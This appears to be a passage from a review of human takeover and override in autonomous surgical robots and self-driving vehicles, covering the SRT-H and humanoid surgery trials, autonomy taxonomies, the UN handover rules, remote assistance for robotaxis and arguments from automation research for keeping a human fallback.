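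Because the two policies communicate in ordinary language, a person can give the instruction in place of the high-level policy. Danford (2025) gives "grab the gallbladder head" as an example of a spoken command. This partly solves a problem with learned policies in factories, which have no stored points for a programmer to correct. A surgeon can tell SRT-H to move an arm slightly to the left without retraining it. The researchers also want to use these corrections as training data so that the system improves with use.

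Spoken correction has limits, though. The system's corrections fall into 18 types of movement, and its training on tissue outside the body included no real bleeding to control, so there is little reason to expect a useful response to "stop that bleed". Speech is also slow, so if an instrument is about to cut the wrong vessel, the surgeon needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the software understanding a sentence. *ARTS* (Ge, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a research platform with a hardware stop that lets a supervisor freeze all three arms regardless of what the software is doing.

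Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, all outside the animals' bodies. It completed all 17 steps on each one without anyone correcting it. The robot still paused for people to do the routine work of loading clips and swapping tools.

Eight successes are impressive but too few to establish a low failure rate. A system that failed in 30% of operations would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Long procedures are also demanding because each step adds a chance of failure. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all of them in only about 84% of operations.

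The robot's ability to recover from mistakes probably explains much of the result. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time and the need for a correction 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction doesn't have to ruin the operation if a better one can follow three seconds later. This is less reassuring when an action can't be undone, such as cutting a duct in the wrong place.

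In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot moved less and its motion was smoother, but it took nearly 41% longer. For this comparison, the researchers modified the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue.

The test included no living patient, no breathing and no emergency. In one demonstration the researchers used red dye to simulate blood, which changed the camera images but didn't require the robot to stop a bleed. The trials on eight gallbladders don't support the university statement in Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* that likens the unexpected scenarios to those in real medical emergencies. Nobody intervened in the trials, so they also don't show how well a surgeon could rescue an operation that was going wrong.

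Other research is at a similar or earlier stage. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. About 70% of the studies concerned moving the endoscope. Of the systems, 62% were tested on artificial models of the body, and the rest in simulation or on tissue outside the body. According to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), robots have autonomously removed three-dimensional masses that resemble tumours in only three studies, and all three left out the hardest part, cutting through the tissue beneath the mass.

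The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) lists camera control, bone cutting, needle placement and suturing along a set path as candidates for early automation. It predicts that automating soft-tissue dissection and bleeding control will take longer. The early candidates can be described largely as geometry, whereas stopping a bleed requires finding its source while blood hides it.

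### A humanoid body under a surgeon's control

In 2026 surgeons at the University of California San Diego removed the gallbladders of two live pigs with a humanoid robot. A surgeon at a console controlled the robot's arms throughout, although it looked far more like a replacement for a surgeon than the da Vinci does. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) report in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* that the humanoid held adapted versions of ordinary surgical instruments and that a person at the bedside did most of the assisting.

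The humanoid body made some parts of teleoperation harder. Instruments that enter through a small incision must pivot around the entry point to avoid pulling on the abdominal wall. Purpose-built robots usually have a mechanism that keeps the pivot in place. The humanoid had to estimate the pivot's position with a camera in its head, and that position shifted as the pig breathed and the robot's base drifted. The team positioned or recalibrated the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. When they paused for such a problem, the robot held its instruments still while they checked the system.

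The delay between the surgeon's hand movement and the robot's was about 156 milliseconds, slightly above the 150 milliseconds considered desirable in earlier studies. In bench tests, the instrument tip strayed by about 1.3 millimetres from a straight line but by about 10 millimetres from a circle 80 millimetres wide. Clinical robots are accurate to about one millimetre.

| | First pig | Second pig |
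|---|---|---|
| Time the surgeon actively controlled the robot | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |
| Times the team positioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than 1 minute | 7 | 4 |

The second operation may have been shorter because of practice, but two pigs and one surgeon are too few to tell. The team had decided in advance to abandon the robot if the animal became unstable, if the surgeon couldn't see or move well enough to continue safely, or if the robot itself made it impossible to finish safely. None of this happened. They controlled minor bleeding and a bile leak in the second operation with suction and heat.

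In both operations, people placed the clips with conventional instruments because no clip applier fitted the teleoperated humanoid. SRT-H was more autonomous, although it controlled the familiar da Vinci arms, and had placed its own clips on dead tissue.

UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* goes further than the paper in two respects. It says two humanoids performed the second operation side by side, whereas the paper mentions a second humanoid only in the first operation, where it briefly held the camera and some tissue. UC San Diego also quotes a surgeon who calls the humanoid just as precise as a dedicated surgical robot. In one exercise with rubber rings, participants made about as many errors with the humanoid as with the research da Vinci. But when 13 surgeons moved pegs across a board, they made more errors with the humanoid and took 560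 seconds on average, compared with 118 with a current da Vinci.

A harness secured the humanoid as a precaution, although the researchers say the system doesn't need one to work. A two-legged robot that loses power beside an operating table could fall onto the patient while its instruments are still inside the patient's body, so holding position after a stop matters even more than in a factory.

In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) gave the same model of humanoid the smaller job of holding the endoscope while a surgeon operated on a cadaver. An operator controlled this robot too, and the researchers note that the operator met the task's mental demands.

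### Ranking the machines

Lee and colleagues searched FDA records from 2015 to December 2023 to establish how much autonomy surgical robots have in practice. They found 49 robots and ranked them by how far each makes and carries out its own decisions.

| Level | What the robot does | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Works under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
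| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 | AquaBeam, TMINI |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a strategy for the individual patient | 3 | TSolution One |
| 4 and 5. Up to full autonomy | Makes more decisions independently | 0 | None |

Of the other two Level 3 robots, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. The FDA first cleared both in 2011, although later versions may have added functions. New Level 2 robots have appeared since 2017, so automation has spread to more kinds of operation without reaching a higher level. The figures count robot models, not operations, and exclude any the FDA has cleared since 2023.

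Machine learning had a small role in these robots. Manufacturers reported it to the FDA for two of them, where it helped with tasks such as aligning scans with the patient and moving the camera. Three more companies advertised machine learning on their websites but did not mention it in their FDA summaries. Only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical test data, including all three at Level 3.

The FDA's terminology leaves little room for ranking surgical robots by autonomy. Since 2015 it has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which according to Lee and colleagues emphasises that the machines have no autonomy because the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. That description fits the da Vinci well but fits the TSolution One poorly, because its arm mills bone while the surgeon's hands are off the cutter.

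Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place the same kind of bone milling at level 4. They emphasise who or what carries out the step that changes the tissue, here a supervised machine. They also put laser eye surgery at level 4, because the laser reshapes the cornea by itself once the surgeon has set the parameters. Their article, a perspective promoting a French programme for operating rooms, describes levels 2 to 4 only as increasing degrees of autonomous action and gives no test for telling level 3 from level 4.

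Lee and colleagues' ranking also has a weakness. They place the TSolution One at Level 3 because its software generates a plan for the individual patient, but Liow and colleagues wrote that the surgeon plans the cuts. If the surgeon does most of the planning, the robot looks more like AquaBeam, which is at Level 2. The same machine therefore has no autonomy, or belongs at Level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the criterion.

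The disagreement could affect how surgical robots are approved. The FDA currently treats all these robots as moderate-risk devices, and most reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots would need the stricter approval process for high-risk devices. If regulators adopted that rule, manufacturers would have a strong interest in which scale the regulators used.

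A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, takes a more useful approach. It divides a medical machine's autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In a knee replacement, these correspond to proposing the cuts, approving them, milling the bone and watching for problems. A single rank hides how differently the machines divide these functions:

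| | Generates options | Selects | Executes | Monitors | How a person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the arms | Surgeon; the robot detects its own faults | Moves differently, stops, or converts to manual surgery |
| Mako | Surgeon, with planning software | Surgeon | Surgeon and robot together | Surgeon; the robot tracks the boundary | Releases or moves the tool, or changes the plan |
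| TSolution One | Planning software and surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon | Corrects the plan beforehand; stops the cutter |
| AquaBeam | Surgeon, from live images | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon | Corrects the map beforehand; stops the jet |
| SRT-H | Software | Software | Robot | Software, with people present | Gives a spoken correction or stops the arms |

The surgeon selects the plan or action in every arrangement except SRT-H. Who makes this selection distinguishes robots in hospitals from the new research systems more clearly than the difference between Levels 3 and 4 does. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) uses the four functions to propose a middle course. The "copilot" would generate options, monitor the tissue and carry out small movements, while the surgeon would choose each task and could override the robot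 at any time.

The technical report offers guidance but does not set safety requirements for particular machines. Those come from standards such as IEC 80601-2-77, which covers the basic safety and essential performance of "robotically assisted surgical equipment" and supplements the general standard for medical electrical equipment. Both this term and the FDA's describe the robot as an assistant.

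Levels of autonomy are still useful for specifying who must notice that something has gone wrong. On Nagy and Haidegger's scale, which derives from one for self-driving vehicles, the surgeon must recognise and solve any adverse event during task-level autonomy. From the next level upwards, the robot must recognise the event and either deal with it or send the surgeon a handover request. SRT-H can detect some of its own mistakes, but its correction flag returns the problem to the same software. A robot would need to request a handover early enough for the surgeon to understand the problem and act while the instruments are inside the patient.

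## Self-driving vehicles: who takes over when the system cannot continue

A driver who takes over from a self-driving car on a motorway can't study the situation while the machine holds still, as a surgeon could when taking over from a robot halfway through a gallbladder removal. The car travels about 30 metres every second. Carmakers and regulators therefore have to decide in advance who will bring the vehicle to safety, how much warning that person gets, and what the car does if nobody responds.

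### The SAE levels

SAE International's taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels are more useful as a guide to who takes over when the system cannot continue than as a score for how capable a car is, which is how people often read them.

At *Level 2* the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. The driver must be ready to take over at any moment and may get no warning. If the software misses a stopped lorry, the driver has to notice the lorry and realise that the car isn't braking. Tesla sells a Level 2 system called "Full Self-Driving", although it requires constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) points out.

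At Level 3, the software does all the driving under limited conditions, such as on a motorway. The driver may stop watching the road but must be able to take over when the car issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system also works only under limited conditions, such as within one city, but it must reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. Level 5 would remove the limits on place and weather, and no company offers it.

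| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Driver, with help on steering or speed at most | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Software | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Software, under limited conditions | Software | Driver, after a takeover request |
| 4 | Software, under limited conditions | Software | Software |
| 5 | Software, everywhere | Software | Software |

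The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer Level 2 on ordinary roads and Level 3 on some motorways. The driver sits behind the same wheel at both levels, which makes them easy to confuse. This mode confusion is dangerous because a driver who believes the car is at Level 3 when it is at Level 2 may stop monitoring the road when the system still depends on them to do it. The UN approves the two kinds of system under separate rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", the Level 2 kind, while Regulation No. 157 covers a Level 3 system for motorways.

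### A handover under Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to cars that drive themselves on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text limited such systems to 60 kilometres per hour, which in practice restricted their use to traffic jams. The amended text allows up to 130, but a system may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes by itself while bringing the car to a stop.

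The driver may look away from the road, for example to watch a film on the car's screen, but must stay awake and available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues a takeover request. The car also monitors signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements and use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it gives a warning, then issues a takeover request after at most 15 seconds.

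The handover then runs as follows:

1. *Request.* For an event it knows about, such as its motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough that it could still stop before the exit if the driver did nothing. For a surprise, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues the request on detection. The driver gets a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and any film on the car's screen stops.
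2. *Escalation.* After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and must include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving and may slow down.
3. *Response.* The driver takes hold of the steering wheel. The system switches off once the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example from a gaze directed at the road or the mirrors. A driver who is holding the wheel can also switch the system off by steering, braking or accelerating.
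4. *Manoeuvre.* If the driver hasn't responded, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes and is otherwise its own lane. The driver can still take over while this is happening.

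At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers 36 metres every second. If it keeps that speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops about 19 seconds and 520 metres after the first signal. At 60 kilometres per hour, the same sequence takes about 14 seconds and 200 metres. Experiments can measure how much of that time a distracted driver needs.

A serious failure can remove the waiting time altogether, so the driver may have the least time to take over when the car is least able to drive safely. If the car loses its power supply or brakes, or an essential part of the driving system fails, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows that the car may then no longer meet the other requirements, and requires only that the car aim for a safe handover.

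Unlike SAE's definition of Level 3, Regulation No. 157 requires a car to reach safety without the driver in ordinary cases, so the driver is the first fallback and the software is the second. Stopping in a live motorway lane is a poor fallback, though, which helps to explain why the faster systems must be able to change lanes.

According to the introduction to the regulation, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules limit this. A driver who brakes without holding the wheel slows the car and triggers a takeover request, while the system keeps steering. The car may also weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. There is a good reason to filter the driver's input: a startled grip on a factory robot's enabling device stops the arm, but the same grip on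 a steering wheel at 130 kilometres per hour could send the car into the next lane. However, the car could also resist the right correction from a driver who has seen something the sensors missed.

When the system switches off, the car can't automatically switch to a lesser mode that keeps steering or holding the speed. This prevents a driver who takes the wheel from wrongly assuming that cruise control is still managing the distance to the car ahead. Emergency braking stays on, and the car may reduce its steering support gradually while the driver gets used to steering again.

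### Help for a car without a driver

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to send a takeover request to. The passenger can usually ask it to pull over, but the software chooses where and how to stop. This is a very weak form of override and would be useless for avoiding a collision. Waymo's current taxis still have a steering wheel, but the company doesn't let riders sit behind it. Many of those riders couldn't safely take over anyway, because they are drunk, asleep or unable to drive.

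Any other help has to come from outside the car. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies to ask what their remote staff do. Six replied that their staff give advice and don't drive the vehicles, while Tesla said its staff can sometimes drive them.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, describes the strictest separation between remote staff and driving controls. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the trucks have no function for remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility likewise states in its letter that its staff cannot access the controls and are "incapable of overriding the vehicle".

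Motional's letter gives an example of how advice works. A taxi encounters unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops, and sends the remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The employee can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The taxi checks its surroundings again when it carries out the plan and won't proceed if it detects an object in the way.

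According to Tesla's letter, its staff can do much more. They can change the car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and they can drive at no more than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field employee.

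This teleoperation is an actual takeover, but under these conditions it cannot prevent most accidents. A Tesla employee who saw a robotaxi heading for a pedestrian at 30 mph could not take control of the car. Remote staff also connect to a car only when Tesla's internal software assigns them to it, so they may well not be watching.

Waymo states in its letter that it has never used remote driving, but it also describes a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says that nobody has used the tool outside training. By providing it, Waymo recognizes that a car can stop in a dangerous place and be unable to leave by itself.

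Markey's office obtained further figures on delay from several companies, which the table combines with the letters.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path; direct the car to stop | 300 ms from the car; 80 ms back |
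| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise; move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US; 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

All the companies say that their software can reject unsafe advice. This helps when the danger is physical. For example, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Other advice is harder to check because a car often asks for help when its software can't interpret the scene. Such advice can determine what the car does even though the software is free to reject it. If an employee says that a stop sign doesn't apply and the road ahead is clear, the software has no reason to reject the advice. In a case that federal crash investigators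 examined, a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote employee gave the car incorrect information.

Interiano writes that Aurora "led the charge" for a clear definition of remote assistance at an industry consortium, which published its best practice in 2023. Waymo then had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote programme, partly to establish whether the work counted as assistance or driving under that practice. An outside audit is better than none, but this one applied a standard that came from the industry.

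### How far a car travels during the delay

Markey's office also criticises Waymo because its staff in the Philippines have a longer delay than those in the United States. How much this delay matters depends on whether they are driving or advising.

During a delay of 250 milliseconds, a car moves 1.1 metres at 10 mph and 7.3 metres at 65 mph. A remote driver experiences the delay twice, because the picture arrives late and the command then has to travel back. The driver also needs time to react, which the table assumes is one second.

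| Speed | 250 ms one way | 250 ms each way | Each way, plus 1 s to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's shoulder tool | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph, Tesla's limit | 1.1 m | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |
| 65 mph | 7.3 m | 14.5 m | 43.6 m |

The car covers these distances before it begins to brake. A remote driver at 10 mph could stop for a pedestrian who steps out ten metres ahead, as long as the connection holds. At 65 mph the car would reach that point about a tenth of a second after the pedestrian appeared on the driver's screen, before the driver could react. Low speed limits therefore make remote driving tolerable.

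Network delay is a small part of the time it takes to get advice. Waymo says an answer takes seconds on average, including the time the employee needs to look at the scene. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, an employee in the Philippines adds two tenths of a second. A scene can change a great deal in five seconds wherever the employee sits, so the car has to keep driving itself and check the advice again before acting on it.

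Markey's office cites research that found remote driving could become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds, but it acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Its criticism of Waymo is much weaker because Waymo's staff do not drive the cars. Its point that each company has in effect set its own limit on delay is stronger. Working conditions also vary by company. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

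The companies also disagree with Markey about what a lost connection shows. They say the car doesn't depend on remote staff for safety because it pulls over or otherwise reaches a safe state by itself. Markey's office answers that a car designed to stop when it loses contact evidently relies on that contact. Both are partly right, because such a car may need people to finish its trip but not to avoid a collision, which is consistent with Level 4. But this holds only if the car can find a safe place to stop, and a fast road without a shoulder may not have one.

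### How often the cars need help

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility wrote that the numbers weren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called them trade secrets but said its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially. Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but those shares don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

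Waymo's staffing figures give a rough upper limit on how many requests for help its staff can answer. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo reports more than four million miles and 400,000 rides in the same period. If an average request took 30 seconds and the staff did nothing else, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or one every three miles. The true number must be lower, since staff also take breaks and wait for requests, but it could be a tenth or a thousandth of that. The ratio of one employee to 43 cars is therefore weak evidence that the cars rarely need help.

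In the letter that opened the inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo remote operator who reportedly intervened around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements, or cases where automated driving ended, over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. Markey's office calls the reason for the gap unclear. The two figures may count different events, because a car that receives advice and keeps driving hasn't disengaged. A regulator would need both figures to judge how much these cars depend on people.

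### Who answers for the vehicle in law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a *user-in-charge* as a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it while it drives itself. The user-in-charge generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself but still has other duties, such as insuring it. If the vehicle issues a takeover request, the user-in-charge has to take control within a set period and is responsible for the driving afterwards. A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, usually a company, to oversee the journey. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

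This arrangement resolves an unfairness in Level 3, where a driver could otherwise legally watch a film and still be prosecuted for a mistake the software made during it. The difficult cases will concern the seconds after a takeover request, when responsibility is about to pass to a driver who may not yet understand the traffic.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of two parallel texts. The UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The framework includes vehicles that can operate with no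 human fallback, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article from the vehicle-security supplier AUTOCRYPT.

Regulation No. 157 specifies a handover almost second by second, which would make little sense for a vehicle with nobody to take over. The new rules instead rely on a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring vehicles in service. This approach is more flexible than a fixed time limit, but it depends more on how well regulators can judge a manufacturer's argument. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation,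 welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning and warns against treating them as the definitive validation of the technology.

In the United States, the states decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for the vehicles, and a separate commission issues permits for passenger services. The state's rules also cover remote staff. Zoox says in its letter that its training for these staff follows the department's requirements, and Nuro says in its letter that the department reviews remote assistants based in California and adds them to the company's permits. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket.

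Texas long required much less. A 2017 law allowed vehicles to operate with nobody on board if they could obey traffic law and met basic equipment and insurance requirements. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before offering commercial driverless service. They must state, among other things, that a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails, and provide a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. The Texas rules thus focus on whether the software can serve as the fallback, and place less emphasis on remote staff than California's do.

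The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) found no federal standards for remote assistance. In a statement on 31 March 2026, it said that Markey had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to investigate. He was also preparing a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, permissible delays and reporting.

### Vehicles without a steering wheel

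NHTSA regulates vehicle design. Many federal safety standards were written when every car had a driver, and some refer to equipment such as brake pedals and mirrors. A manufacturer that leaves these out must show that its vehicle still complies or obtain an exemption.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in which passengers sit facing each other. Zoox states in its letter that it received the first demonstration exemption NHTSA has given to a domestic manufacturer. The exemption expressly permits Zoox to use remote guidance, subject to training and reporting requirements. These federal requirements apply only to Zoox. Tesla also designed its two-seat Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals, and the car came under US investigation in 2026.

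The developers argue for removing the wheel because Level 4 software must, by definition, reach safety by itself, so a wheel adds nothing to the design's safety and lets passengers interfere. Someone who wakes from a nap and grabs the wheel probably knows less about the traffic than the software does. Google's car project, which later became Waymo, reached a similar view about drivers. It dropped a motorway system that relied on human takeover after employees testing it stopped paying attention and one fell asleep. Removing the wheel also frees space, which can make a vehicle easier to use for people who can't drive, and prevents a company from blaming a passenger for failing to intervene.

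The strongest reason to keep a steering wheel is that it lets a person move the car after it has stopped. When remote advice doesn't solve the problem, Motional sends someone to the car. If the car has a wheel, a field employee or police officer can drive it out of the way of an ambulance. A wheel also lets an owner drive a private car beyond the area where its software works. The argument for a wheel is much weaker in a moving taxi, because it depends on the passenger being sober, licensed, in the driver's seat and watching the road.

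The two cases therefore conflict less than they seem to. Controls that only trained staff and emergency crews could unlock would keep most of the benefit without encouraging passengers to use them. A stranded vehicle with no such controls needs a tow truck or a remote driver, so companies that remove the steering wheel may come to rely more on the remote driving that most of them now say they don't do.

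## Why keep a human takeover route: the arguments and the objections

People who want a driverless taxi to keep its steering wheel have different reasons. Some expect the software to meet a situation its designers never considered. Others expect a sensor or a power supply to fail, or want a person to answer for what the car does. People give the same reasons for keeping a takeover route in factory and surgical robots. Some of these reasons support only a way to stop the machine safely, which is much easier to provide than a way for a person to take over.

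### Conditions that nobody foresaw

The argument from unforeseen conditions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers can prepare a machine only for conditions that they foresee.
2. A machine at work in the world will sometimes meet other conditions.
3. A person can handle some of those conditions better than the machine can.
4. Therefore, a person should be able to take over.

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, explains that software that searches for the best solution considers only the variables its designers chose to include, and nobody can list every variable in advance where weather or accidents play a part. Her example of human skill is US Airways Flight 1549, which lost engine power near New York in 2009. The captain chose to land on the Hudson River instead of trying to reach a nearby airport.

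Cummings also describes how, during that landing, the aircraft's computers trimmed the plane, calculated the ideal glide speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find difficult to hold. The captain chose where to go while software did much of the flying. A person may therefore need a way to change the machine's goal more than a way to control its every movement.

The third premise also weakens as machines improve. In 2014 Cummings thought it extremely difficult for a driverless car to follow a traffic officer's gestures. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. A weaker version of the premise still holds, because a good record in familiar conditions can't show how a machine will behave in untested ones.

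Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only when stopping isn't good enough. A robot that finds a crooked part in its clamp can stop and wait for a worker to straighten it. Bainbridge's (1983) paper on process plants and aircraft, *Ironies of Automation*, recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. In her view, the difficult cases are processes that have to be stabilised instead, such as an aircraft in flight. Knee surgery is similar, because once the knee is open, somebody has to finish the operation.

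### Parts that fail

A second argument starts from breakdowns, which can happen even in conditions that the designers foresaw perfectly:

1. Sensors, software and power supplies sometimes fail.
2. A machine with a failed part may be unable to continue safely, and may not detect the failure.
3. Therefore, a person who doesn't depend on the failed part should be able to intervene.

A person who can take over isn't always an independent safeguard. If a camera fails, a remote assistant who sees the road only through that camera has no more information than the software. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice caused its airspeed sensors to give false readings. The pilots had full authority to fly the aircraft, but Cummings says they couldn't cope with the uncertainty because they lacked the relevant knowledge and experience.

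A machine can deal with many failures without a person. For example, brakes that close when the power goes off will hold a factory arm whether or not anyone is watching. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) makes this a general design aim for machines that sometimes need human help. He calls such a machine "strong" if its planning allows for human help and it stays safe even when that help is late or mistaken, whereas a weak one can end up in danger while it waits.

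One of Zilberstein's examples is a Mars rover that enters a safe mode when something goes wrong. It keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with Earth and waits for engineers to make a new plan. If the battery ran down for good, the rover would be in what he calls a dead end, where even a person couldn't help it finish its task. He suggests that planning software should first avoid dead ends and then minimize the cost of reaching the goal. He also expects a fairly small plan can often cover every way of staying safe, even if it doesn't cover every way of finishing the job.

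This answers much of the argument from failure, because a strong machine needs no sudden rescue. But in calling a machine strong, Zilberstein assumes that someone will eventually respond, and a design that is safe for a one-minute wait may be unsafe for an hour's wait. A stopped robotaxi can wait a long time on a quiet street but not in a motorway lane, and a patient under anaesthetic can't wait long either. A takeover route is still useful in those urgent cases, and it works far better if the machine has first given the person a few minutes to respond.

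### The person who is out of practice

Bainbridge doubted that the person kept for emergencies could do the job. She noticed that designers often see operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include the hardest task, taking over when something has gone wrong.

She gave several reasons why people do this badly. Physical skills fade without use, especially timing and the sense of how strongly to act. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of watching, the experienced operator may do the same, and can't easily tell whether the process is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it.

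An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time. An emergency is also likely to require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual when they probably have less.

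Having a person watch the machine doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Asking them to write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the machine, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm fails.

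The objection barely applies to a factory worker, who doesn't need to weld well to press a stop button. Surgeons who use a bone-milling robot today are supposed to be fully qualified in the conventional operation, but a surgeon who trained mostly with robots would have less conventional skill to fall back on. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants whose operators had learned their skills before automation arrived. The objection is most serious for the owner of a self-driving car, who may go months without driving and then have to take over at motorway speed.

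The obvious reply is to have operators practise. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that was impractical, training on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Cummings similarly argues that a pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown just as long without any. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators learn so little from daily work. A hospital or a robotaxi company could pay for regular practice, but private car owners seem unlikely to book simulator sessions.

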